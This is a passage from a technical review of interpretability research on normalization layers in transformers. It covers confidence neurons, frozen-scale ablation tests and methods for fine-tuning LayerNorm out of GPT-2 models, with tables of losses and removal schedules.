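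The studies also used different text and components. Rushing and Nanda kept the tokens on which each head contributed most, where its output is more likely to line up with the stream. Gupta and colleagues used one kind of sentence and removed groups of heads for which the models have known substitutes. When those substitutes compensate more, normalization accounts for a smaller share of self-repair, even if the scale changes by the same amount. Separating these explanations would require deleting and swapping the same heads on both kinds of text, and reporting the normalization term in logits for both the correct token and the difference between two tokens.

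## Checking whether the model makes use of the rescaling

A model could have learned to rely on the scale in ordinary use, even if the rescaling that follows an ablation is mostly a by-product of the experiment. If it has, freezing the scale or removing normalization also removes part of what the model computes. The best evidence that trained models rely on the scale comes from confidence neurons in the last MLP layer.

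### How a confidence neuron works

Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed these neurons in the final layer of GPT-2, where they write unusually long vectors with little effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found that increasing the neurons' activation has an unusually large effect on the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues then worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Training penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that such long vectors must improve predictions in some way other than directly through the logits.

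In the toy model, for example, the stream is (8, 6, 0, 0) and the scale is 5. Two candidate tokens have the unembedding rows (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), so neither logit depends directly on the third entry. A neuron that writes (0, 0, 7.5, 0) lengthens the stream from 10 to 12.5 and raises the scale to 6.25.

| Situation | Scale | Logits | Probability of the leading token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 6.25 | 2.24 and 1.28 | 72.3% |
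| Neuron removed, live scale | 5 | 2.80 and 1.60 | 76.9% |
| Neuron removed, frozen scale | 6.25 | 2.24 and 1.28 | 72.3% |

The neuron lowers the model's confidence without changing which token ranks first. With the normalization scale held fixed, it contributes nothing to either token's logit, so direct logit attribution would miss it.

Real unembedding matrices also have directions that barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found them with a singular value decomposition, which splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value that measures how strongly it affects the logits. The decomposition gives 768 directions for GPT-2 small, and their singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively to the last dozen or so directions, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space.

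### Separating the path through the scale

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated final-layer neurons one at a time, once with the final normalization scale recomputed and once with it frozen. They measured the average absolute change in the loss, the negative log probability of the correct next token. They call the result with the scale frozen the direct effect. Only the final normalization layer and the unembedding come after these neurons, so any difference between the two results must come from the final scale.

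They compared six confidence neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the confidence neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They then repeated the measurement in other models, calculating the share of the effect that depends on the scale as one minus the ratio of the effect with the scale frozen to the effect with it unfrozen.

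| Model | Normalization | Share that depends on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | About 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | About 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | RMSNorm | About 80% |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect remains when the scale is held fixed. Both kinds of normalization layer appear in both groups, so the kind of layer doesn't explain the difference. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training do. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest, which gives it more room to write long vectors without changing the logits.

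The shares are computed from absolute changes, so they do not strictly divide the effect into two parts. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss on a token by 0.01 with the scale frozen, and the change in scale lowers it by 0.06. The live effect is then 0.05 in absolute terms and the scale's share is 80 percent, although the effect through the scale is 0.06, which is larger than the whole live effect.

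### Confidence neurons on ordinary text

Any component with a long output vector changes the scale, whether or not this helps the prediction. An effect through the scale is therefore not by itself evidence that the model uses the rescaling, so Stolfo and colleagues also looked at when the neurons are active.

Capping the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small at its average value slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly and raised it on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one example, the model strongly but wrongly expected "otherapy" as the next token, and the neuron's high activation reduced the loss from the mistake. The strongest confidence neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern. Both neurons work like a hedge, raising the loss slightly on most tokens and lowering it substantially on a few.

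The clearest case is repeated text, where the model can predict the second copy of a passage by copying the first and becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped neuron 2378's activation at its first-copy average during the second copy. This reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent, and by up to 20 percent in natural text with repeated six-token phrases.

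The team also found that induction heads help activate the neuron. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. When the researchers forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's average activation during repetition fell from about 9 to about 4. Interfering with other heads in the same layers had little effect. Replacing the head's output with its average during repetition left the activation at about 8, so the neuron responds mainly to a general sign that text is repeating, and much less to the particular token being copied. The change in scale occurs even when nothing has been removed, so it can't be an artefact of ablation.

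Not all the neurons reduce confidence, since capping two others, 584 and 2123, during repetition slightly raised the entropy. A neuron could sharpen the prediction through the normalization scale if its output opposes what other components have written to the same directions, because it would then shorten the residual stream.

### The same neurons without normalization

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing the normalization. They ranked the final-layer neurons of GPT-2 Medium by the length of each neuron's output vector divided by how unevenly that vector affects the logits. The same three neurons, 1083, 1108 and 3144, ranked highest in the original model, the ordinarily fine-tuned model and the model without LayerNorm. They then mean-ablated each of the three on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

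In the original model, ablating any of the three neurons raised the loss, with the largest increase for neuron 3144. Because mean ablation keeps a neuron's average output, the higher loss shows that each neuron's variation from token to token improves the predictions overall. Ablating all three together reduced the entropy by more than 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effects were much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning and disappeared in the LN-free model.

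The weakening under ordinary fine-tuning makes the comparison less decisive. The fine-tuned model still has its normalization layers, and it received the same number of training steps as the LN-free one. Part of the drop between the original and the LN-free model would therefore have happened even with normalization kept, and only the remaining drop, from a small effect to none, can count as evidence about normalization. Baroni and colleagues attribute the weakening to their fine-tuning settings. They also found that the effective null space had shrunk slightly, so the neurons' vectors may no longer fit inside it as well.

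Even that remaining step has two possible explanations. The LN-free model lacks normalization, but the team also trained it with an extra loss term that evens out the length of the stream across tokens. That term might have made the neurons less variable, which would by itself shrink the effect of mean ablation, and the paper doesn't report their activations. The frozen-scale test avoids this problem because it compares two runs of a model with the same weights. The two tests agree for GPT-2, which makes the conclusion fairly safe there, but the frozen-scale test is the stronger evidence.

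The neurons kept their long output vectors in the LN-free model, although those vectors no longer affected the predictions. A neuron can therefore have the weights of a confidence neuron without functioning as one.

It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three neurons made it more confident, and they describe this as a difference from the smaller models. But entropy fell in GPT-2 Medium, which means that model also became more confident, so they must have misreported the direction for one of the two models.

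The first version of the paper concluded that normalization cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it at inference. The narrower claim fits better with the confidence neurons, because a model can use a mechanism and still do almost as well without it once fine-tuning has adjusted everything else.

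### Newer models

Work since 2024 has looked for confidence neurons in newer models, but without repeating the frozen-scale test. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. They gave the models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model copied the false answer, gave the answer it had learned in training, or gave a different one. They then mean-ablated the confidence neurons.

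The ablation made copying somewhat more common. When the team ablated 12 neurons in Phi-1.5, the model switched to the copied answer in 2.5 percent of the cases where its answer had been neither copied nor learned, compared with 0.3 percent when the team ablated random sets of 12 neurons. The matching figure for Llama-3-8B was 6.2 percent. Only 0.4 percent of the answers that Phi-1.5 had learned in training switched.

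These switches are poor evidence that the models use the scale. Tighidet and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token as the model's answer, and the final scale can't change which token that is unless the model has biases, which Llama-3-8B lacks. The ablated neurons are in the last layer, so the final scale is the only scale they can affect. The switches in Llama-3-8B must therefore come from the neurons' fixed-scale contributions. In the other models with LayerNorm, which have biases, rescaling could still change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

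The way the team selected neurons may partly explain this. They chose neurons with small, even effects on the logits and outputs in the effective null space, but dropped the requirement of a long output vector. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had shorter output vectors than the other neurons in the layer. A short vector has little effect on the scale, so these may not be confidence neurons in the original sense.

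*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives a further reason for caution, because it questions whether the null space really has no effect on predictions. Xu took the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. On 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the part of the final stream along these directions with its average, holding the scale fixed, and compared the effect with that of equally long changes in random directions. The logits moved less than in the random case, but the predicted probabilities and the loss changed several times as much on average. The result also held when the model recomputed the scale.

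This is because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on a few. After "She poured the milk into the", the likely candidates include "cup" and "glass". A direction that separates only those two barely changes the logits as a whole but can determine which word the model predicts. The effect is uneven, and the 10% of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for most of the total.

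Xu's result means that a small effect on the logits overall can't establish that a neuron works through the scale. It might also help explain why freezing the scale removed so little of the effect in Pythia, though nobody has tested this. It doesn't overturn the findings in GPT-2, which was not among the ten models and whose smallest singular values are close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues also used a narrower band, between 1 and 2 percent of the directions.

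*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether confidence neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It picked ten neurons from each model's last layer, found that they were largely the same before and after post-training, with similar output weights, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a neuron with unchanged output weights can still be active at different times or have a different effect, as the LN-free GPT-2 models show.

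### What normalization can compute

Confidence neurons use the final scale, which can only sharpen or flatten a prediction. A normalization layer inside a network can do more, because later layers can build on its output. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the problem of separating the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no linear network can solve.

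Their solution first maps each point (x, y) to the vector ((x − y)/√2, 0.5), using a linear step plus a constant. It then divides the vector by its length and takes the second entry.

| Point | Class | Vector | Length | Second entry after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | A | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | B | (−0.707, 0.5) | 0.866 | 0.577 |
| (1, 0) | B | (0.707, 0.5) | 0.866 | 0.577 |

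Any threshold between 0.577 and 1 now separates the classes. Before the division, the second entry was 0.5 for all four points, so the answer comes entirely from the length. Dividing by a constant instead would leave the classes indistinguishable.

Ni and colleagues prove the much more general result that a network of only linear layers and LayerNorm, with three neurons per layer, can assign any labels to any set of distinct points if the number of layers can grow in proportion to the number of points.

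Networks whose only nonlinear step is normalization can also learn solutions through ordinary training. In 2022, Eric Winsor showed in Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* that normalization can stretch data, which approximates taking the sign of a number, or fold it, which approximates taking the absolute value. With a temperature as input, stretching would separate hot from cold, and folding would separate extreme temperatures from moderate ones. Small networks of this kind learned to separate two interlocking spirals and to classify handwritten digits.

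None of this shows that language models compute in this way. Normalization was the only source of nonlinearity in these networks, whereas a transformer also has MLP neurons and attention, which can do the same things more directly. The proof by Ni and colleagues also doesn't address what training will find. For trained language models, the well-supported case is still the adjustment of confidence at the last layer. The studies described here don't document a comparable case at an intermediate normalization layer, but they don't show that none exists.

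### Running the check on a new component

Stolfo and colleagues' comparison works for any component, and it takes little computation for a final-layer neuron. A researcher mean-ablates the component twice, once letting the final normalization scale change and once with it frozen, and records the signed change in loss and entropy on each token. As a control, the researcher does the same two runs for other components in the layer whose output vectors have about the same length. Stolfo and colleagues did not match their random neurons for length, so their control was weaker than it could have been. Mean ablation is better here than zero ablation, which would change the scale on every token.

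The four-point classifier gives a clear result if we treat the first entry of the vector as the output of one component. When we remove that entry and recompute the length, every point becomes (0, 0.5), so all four give 1 and the classifier fails. When we remove it but keep the recorded lengths, class A still gives 1 and class B still gives 0.577, so the classifier works perfectly, which shows that the component matters only through its effect on the scale.

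For a component in an earlier layer, the researcher should freeze only the final scale before freezing all the scales. If the effect remains when only the final scale is frozen but disappears when they all are, it depends on an intermediate normalization layer. The researcher can then unfreeze the scales one at a time to find which layer it is.

If freezing the scale removes most of the effect, the component acts through the scale, but this may not improve the model's predictions. We can conclude that the model uses the rescaling only if ablating the component, while letting the scale change, makes predictions worse on average. The evidence is stronger if something earlier in the model also controls when the component is active. The three neurons in GPT-2 Medium meet the first condition, and neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small meets the second. Researchers who find such a component should let the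 final scale change when studying confidence, but can still freeze it when studying which token the model ranks highest.

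## Removing normalization from a trained model by fine-tuning

A frozen scale makes a normalization layer linear only on the prompt where the researcher recorded the scale. If the layer divided by the same constant on every prompt, it would always be linear, and ablating a component could never rescale the others. Researchers can get such a model by training without normalization from the start or by removing normalization from a trained model. They can also train with a simpler function in place of normalization, which removes the shared scale but leaves some coupling.

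### Training without normalization

Heimersheim noted in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) that the only language transformers available without LayerNorm until then had been tiny. One was Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel, a four-layer model of short, simple stories. Its components can still influence one another, because attention and the MLPs take their input from the residual stream, but not through a normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization to work only for small language models. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall list several other ways to stabilize training in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), including ReZero, which makes very deep transformers trainable by multiplying each layer's output by a learned number that starts at zero. But these methods don't help a researcher who wants to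 study a model that already exists.

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization layer with a function called Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(x) = tanh(αx)

The model learns α and applies the function to each entry of the vector separately. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so it limits extreme values much as normalization does, but without needing a statistic of the whole vector. Language and vision models with DyT trained stably and performed well.

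In the toy model with the stream (8, 6, 0, 0), the head wrote only to the second entry. Under RMSNorm, removing the head raised the first entry of the normalized vector from 1.6 to 2. Under DyT, the first entry would not change. Components that write to the same entry still interact. Suppose two components each add 1 to an entry and α is 1. The output is tanh(2) = 0.96, and removing either component leaves tanh(1) = 0.76. Splitting the output equally would credit each component with 0.48, but removing one lowers the output by only 0.20, which would look like self-repair in an ablation.

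In a real model, most components write to most entries, so this interaction is common. No single ratio can correct for it, because each entry has its own slope. A final DyT layer can also change which token ranks first when the residual stream vector gets longer without changing direction, because it shrinks large entries proportionally more than small ones. Kanavalau and colleagues note that Derf, a 2026 successor, also leaves a nonlinear step in the model.

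### The first removal from GPT-2

Heimersheim started from the observation that the scale varies little between tokens, except at the first token of a text and at the end-of-text tokens that separate documents. A normalization layer might therefore manage with a constant S̄, the average scale, in place of S:

output = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / S̄ + β

Everything in this formula folds into the next weight matrix and its bias, so the layer can disappear from the finished model.

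The rest of the network, however, was trained on inputs of a standard size. If a token's scale is 8 and the constant is 10, the next component receives an input that is 20 percent too small. When Heimersheim made the change in all layers at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning could not repair the model. For comparison, giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability produces a loss of 10.8. Changing a few layers at a time and fine-tuning in between worked. The loss jumped after a change, sometimes to about 20, and then came back down.

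Heimersheim first removed the normalization layers before the MLPs, then those before attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. The layer before attention feeds both the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and the values, which are what the head copies. Heimersheim treated these as separate paths and removed normalization from the value path later because that path was more sensitive to its removal.

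The first token has a much larger scale than the others, so Heimersheim used a second average as the constant for first tokens and, on the value path, for end-of-text tokens too. Both averages came from only 16 prompts. Heimersheim removed these exceptions towards the end of fine-tuning, so the finished model divides by one constant per layer at every position.

The fine-tuning text was OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Each step used 491,520 tokens, so a typical run of 1,000 steps used about 500 million tokens. It took about two hours on one A100 GPU. Heimersheim tried five schedules and, as a control, fine-tuned GPT-2 small with its normalization intact. The table gives two of the schedules, each next to the control with the same number of steps and kind of learning-rate schedule.

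| Model | Steps | Learning rate | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on The Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 small | 0 | – | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned with normalization | 1,000 | Constant | 2.989 | 2.880 | 29.82% |
| Fine-tuned without normalization | 1,000 | Constant | 3.014 | 2.926 | 29.54% |
| Fine-tuned with normalization | 1,200 | Varied | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
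| Fine-tuned without normalization | 1,200 | Varied | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

On OpenWebText, the LN-free models have a lower loss than the original GPT-2, but the control's loss is lower still. All the fine-tuned models, including the control, were trained on this kind of text, so the effect of removing normalization is better measured against the control than against the original. In the 1,000-step runs, the LN-free model's loss is 0.025 higher than the control's, which means that it gives the correct token about 2.5 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The 1,200-step model has the lowest loss of the five LN-free models but a slightly larger gap of 0.034, because the varied learning rate lowered the control's loss more.

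On The Pile, the gaps are about 0.05. Heimersheim estimated from published scaling laws that a difference of this size separates a model of 117 million parameters from one of 93 million at the same compute budget. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings, is less informative here because even the original model scores only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

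The removal schedule also affects the final loss. In the worst run, Heimersheim removed normalization from all the MLP and attention inputs at step 50, and the loss on OpenWebText never fell below 3.1 again. The run that spread the removals most widely avoided large spikes but ended with a loss of 3.006, slightly worse than the best run, so a smooth loss curve doesn't guarantee the best final model. In the two runs with a varied learning rate, the loss began to rise near the end, long after the last removal, and Heimersheim could not explain why.

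### A protocol for the whole GPT-2 family

Heimersheim warned that larger models might depend more on normalization or be harder to fine-tune without it. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, then made two main changes to the method and removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Heimersheim computed the average scales before training, but they drift as the weights change. The new protocol recomputes each layer's average on every batch and fixes it only when the layer is removed. For GPT-2 Large and XL, where a single batch gives a less reliable estimate, it uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new batch's average into a running value.

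The other change was an auxiliary loss, added to the ordinary prediction loss, that encourages the model to give all tokens a similar scale:

L_aux = λ × average over all tokens of (S − Ŝ)²

Here S is a token's scale at the final normalization layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target Ŝ is the average scale over the batch, leaving out first tokens and end-of-text tokens, but the penalty still applies to those tokens. Suppose three ordinary tokens have scales of 9, 10 and 11 and the first token has a scale of 60. The target is 10, the squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 2,500, and nearly all of the penalty comes from the first token. The penalty therefore pulls the scales of first and end-of-text tokens towards those of the others, whereas Heimersheim had given them a separate constant. The team applied the penalty only at the final normalization layer because the stream at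 every position passes through that layer.

For GPT-2 Small, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune on OpenWebText for 20 steps with all normalization in place. Keep the auxiliary loss on throughout.
2. At step 20, fix the scale of the normalization layer before the first block's MLP at its current average. Do the same for the next block every two steps, ending at step 42.
3. From step 44 to step 66, fix the scales on the query and key paths, again one block every two steps.
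4. From step 68 to step 101, fix the scales on the value paths, one block every three steps.
5. At step 104, fix the scale of the final normalization layer.
6. Continue fine-tuning until step 300.

A model with 25 normalization layers needs 37 separate removals, because each normalization layer before attention requires two. GPT-2 XL needs 145. The larger models follow the same order, with longer waits between removals.

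| Model | MLP inputs | Queries and keys | Values | Final layer | End of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 |
| Medium | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 |
| Large | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 |
| XL | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 |

The strength λ of the auxiliary loss was 0.1 for Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. The peak learning rate also fell with size, from 0.0006 for the two smaller models to 0.0001 for XL.

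### Losses and costs

Baroni and colleagues compared each LN-free model with the original and with a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps. The losses below are for The Pile, excluding sequences with tokens absent from OpenWebText. The LN-free GPT-2 XL fails badly on some of the excluded text.

| Model | Steps | GPU hours | Original | Fine-tuned control | LN-free | Gap to original | Gap to control |
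|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 1.5 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 500 | 3.5 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Large | 600 | 8 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| XL | 800 | 26 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The original GPT-2 is the better baseline at every size, and the paper reports the gap between it and the model without normalization. That gap is the relevant number for a researcher who wants to replace the original GPT-2, but it overstates how much removing normalization hurts performance, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText makes the models slightly worse on other text even when nothing is removed. In GPT-2 Large, this effect accounts for about nine tenths of the gap.

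On OpenWebText itself, the gaps to the control were 0.067 for Small, 0.025 for Medium, 0.014 for Large and 0.025 for XL. All four LN-free models did better there than the original GPT-2 models, for the same reason as in Heimersheim's experiment.

For GPT-2 small, the new protocol used about 157 million tokens instead of the roughly 500 million in Heimersheim's, but the result isn't clearly better. The gap to the control was larger than in Heimersheim's 1,000-step run on OpenWebText (0.067 versus 0.025) and smaller on the unfiltered Pile (0.034 versus 0.046). The two studies evaluated slightly different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The main advantage of the newer protocol is that it also works for the larger models.

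Baroni and colleagues found that the amount of fine-tuning data grows more slowly than the model, and they take this as a sign that removal is feasible at larger sizes. From Small to XL, parameters increase about 12-fold and tokens only 2.6-fold, to 413 million. But this trend covers only four models from one family, and the length of each run depends on a schedule the team chose. Nobody has established the minimum amount of data needed. GPU time grew about 17-fold, and the listed hours cover only the successful runs, not the search for working settings. Large and XL also needed GPUs with 180 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for the smaller models.

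### How removal fails

Removing normalization before the MLPs caused the largest jumps in the loss, while removing it from the query, key and value paths caused only small ones. This doesn't establish that the MLPs depend most on normalization, because their normalization was also removed first. By the time the schedule reached attention, the model had already trained for a while with constant scales, and the auxiliary loss had evened out the scale of the residual stream.

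The model usually recovered from the jumps before the MLPs. Most outright failures occurred on the value path, where the loss curve gave less warning. The gradient typically exploded in these runs, either over several steps or in a single one. Anyone who runs a removal should therefore plot the gradient norm as well as the loss, and keep a checkpoint from before the value removals begin.

Neither study establishes why the value path is so fragile, but the first token is a plausible cause. In GPT-2 Medium, an early attention layer lengthens the first token's stream from about 500 to about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. If a constant suited to ordinary tokens replaces the scale, the value vectors at the first token are several times too large. Many heads attend strongly to the first token, so they would copy these oversized vectors to the rest of the text. On the query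 and key path, a wrong scale can distort the attention weights, but they still sum to 1. An oversized MLP input at first affects only its own position.

Two further results fit this explanation. Baroni and colleagues found that in some runs they could remove normalization from all the MLP inputs, or from all the query and key paths, at once, but they always had to wait between removals on the value paths. In Heimersheim's 1,000-step run, however, all 12 value paths of GPT-2 small lost their normalization in the same step and the model recovered. That run still had a separate constant for first tokens and end-of-text tokens at that step. The runs also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

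An early version of the protocol without the auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models. Even with the auxiliary loss, finding suitable settings for GPT-2 Large and XL took a lot of compute.

#### The gap that more training does not close

The gap between the LN-free models and the controls stayed roughly constant with longer fine-tuning, though Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. They concluded that normalization provides a small benefit that further fine-tuning can't replace.

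The fine-tuning schedules suggest that the gap did not come from unfinished recovery. After the final removal, GPT-2 Small had 196 steps left to recover and GPT-2 Large had only 66. If unfinished recovery were the cause, we would expect a larger gap in GPT-2 Large, but its gap was much smaller.

However, besides keeping their normalization, the controls had no auxiliary loss and didn't go through dozens of sudden changes. Either of these differences could have a lasting effect on the weights. The paper doesn't include a control that kept its normalization but trained with the auxiliary loss, which would show how much of the gap comes from that loss. Testing a different removal method can also help explain the gap, because a gap caused by the absence of normalization should be about the same however the normalization was removed.

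### Turning normalization down gradually

Heimersheim had suggested fading each layer out instead of switching it off. Kanavalau and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called TaperNorm, in which every layer computes a mixture of its normal output and a constant rescaling. Writing x for the centred input and leaving out the bias, this is

output = g × (γ ⊙ x / S) + (1 − g) × (c × γ̃ ⊙ x)

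The gate g starts at 1, so the layer begins as ordinary normalization. The gate then falls smoothly to 0, after which the layer no longer uses S. The constant c is the value that best matches the two halves of the formula just before the gate starts to fall. γ̃ begins as a copy of γ and then trains separately. One gate controls all the layers. It falls from 1 to 0 between steps 25 and 100 of 300 for GPT-2 Small, and between steps 50 and 700 of 800 for GPT-2 XL.

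This result shows that fine-tuning can remove normalization from all layers simultaneously without breaking the model, but the change has to be gradual enough for the weights to adjust.

Kanavalau and colleagues fine-tuned one version that keeps the final normalization layer and one that has none. They used the same number of steps as Baroni and colleagues and compared both versions with that team's models on filtered Pile text.

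| Model | Fine-tuned control | LN-free, one layer at a time | Gradual, final layer kept | Gradual, all layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.811 | 2.876 | 2.837 | 2.842 |
| Medium | 2.572 | 2.635 | 2.594 | 2.619 |
| Large | 2.507 | 2.516 | 2.491 | 2.481 |
| XL | 2.382 | 2.399 | 2.384 | 2.400 |

With all layers removed, the gradual method shrinks the gap for GPT-2 Small from 0.065 to 0.030, and GPT-2 Large does better than its control. So at least part of the gap that Baroni and colleagues found depends on the removal method. The gradual method isn't always better. On OpenWebText, its fully LN-free XL model was 0.051 behind the control, twice the gap of the stepwise protocol's model. No repeated runs are reported, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

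#### Why the final layer is different

The final normalization layer controls how large the residual stream's norm can grow during training. The layer's Jacobian maps any small change along the stream's own direction to zero. The model therefore can't reduce its loss by making the stream longer, and the gradient has no component in that direction.

Without the final normalization layer, a longer stream produces larger logits. In the earlier example, two tokens have logits of 12 and 10. If the first is correct, the loss is 0.127. Ignoring biases, making the stream 10 percent longer widens the gap from 2 to 2.2 and lowers the loss to 0.105. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that whenever the correct token has the highest logit, the gradient pushes the stream to grow. They call this effect logit chasing. When they removed the final normalization layer from small models without doing anything to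 counteract the effect, the logits grew rapidly.

Their remedy is a penalty much like the auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues, but with a fixed target:

penalty = λ × average over all tokens of (S − S_target)²

S_target is the average scale recorded while the normalization is still fully active. The earlier auxiliary loss uses the current average instead, so it is zero whenever all tokens have the same scale, whether that is 10 or 20. It evens out the stream's length across tokens without limiting that length. The lack of a limit might contribute to the overconfidence that Baroni and colleagues saw in their LN-free models, but Kanavalau and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so the connection is untested.

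Keeping the final normalization layer gave the most reliable training, but it also keeps the form of coupling that matters most for direct logit attribution. Removing a component from such a model still rescales every other component's contribution to the logits by S/S', but it no longer rescales inputs inside the network. This could even help a study of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda's accounting can't separate the effect of rescaled inputs from other responses of later components, and in a model with only a final normalization layer there would be no rescaled inputs to separate. Kanavalau and colleagues didn't run any ablations.

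Removing normalization everywhere eliminates rescaling, but the model can still repair itself after an ablation because later attention heads and MLPs can still respond to it.

#### Removing normalization during the original training

Kanavalau and colleagues also used the gate while training small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. These models start training with RMSNorm and finish without it, so they get its stabilizing effect early on. At sizes from 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all but the final normalization layer raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8 percent. Each figure averages six runs, except that the team excluded one unusually bad run of a 9-million-parameter model with no normalization.

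Removing normalization makes generation modestly faster. When Kanavalau and colleagues folded the constants into the weights, the 30-million-parameter model generated text 15 to 18 percent faster on an H100 GPU. They kept the final normalization layer in this test, since one layer makes little difference to the total.

### Other architectures and larger models

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalization layers from a model of GPT-2 small's size with a different attention function and MLP activation. Somani wanted to prove properties of small circuits with an automatic solver, and the square root and division in LayerNorm are hard for such a solver to handle. Removing the layers after training raised the loss on OpenWebText by only 0.0087. By comparison, models that Somani trained from scratch with BandNorm, a substitute that is easier for the solver,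 had losses 0.18 to 0.20 above the ordinary baseline.

The figure of 0.0087 probably understates how much removing normalization harms performance, because the LN-free model had 5,000 extra training steps and was compared with the source model before those steps. On a second collection of text, WikiText-103, the LN-free model did better than its source, with a perplexity of 52.5 instead of 57.2 (lower is better). Somani notes that the extra training may explain part of this improvement. The extra training may also have hidden some of the harm on OpenWebText, as a comparison with the original GPT-2 would have done in Heimersheim's experiment.

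GPT-2 XL is the largest model in any of these studies. Baroni and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the new title of their paper's ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. That version makes the narrower claim about normalization's role. The team's conference slides from April 2026 still listed two open questions, what causes the instability and whether removal generalizes beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

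There is even less evidence for models with RMSNorm, such as Llama. Only the TinyStories models in these experiments started with RMSNorm, and they have at most 30 million parameters. Kanavalau and colleagues caution that they didn't test the extreme activations found in modern language models. When a few entries dominate the stream at some tokens, the scale can differ greatly between tokens, so a single constant is a poor substitute. In GPT-2, this happened mainly at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, and handling it still required a special constant or an auxiliary loss.

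## Judging whether a model without normalization can stand in for the original

An LN-free GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original, but a good substitute for interpretability research should also be easier to analyse. Its internals and behaviour should be close enough to the original's for findings to carry over. Baroni and colleagues tested their LN-free models for each of these properties, with mixed results.

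A researcher should first check that the loaded model lacks normalization. The first released LN-free GPT-2 small keeps its LayerNorm modules so that it works with standard GPT-2 software, but disables them numerically. It sets ε to 10¹², so each module divides by about 10⁶ whatever the input, and a gain of about 10⁶ cancels the division. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, overwrites ε when it loads the model, which turns normalization back on and leaves the huge gain in place. The researcher can fix this by restoring ε or replacing the modules with identity functions, and should then confirm that the logits match those from the standard software.

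### Does analysis get easier?

Direct logit attribution becomes exact in a model without LayerNorm because the scale is constant. Many researchers expected attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, to improve similarly.

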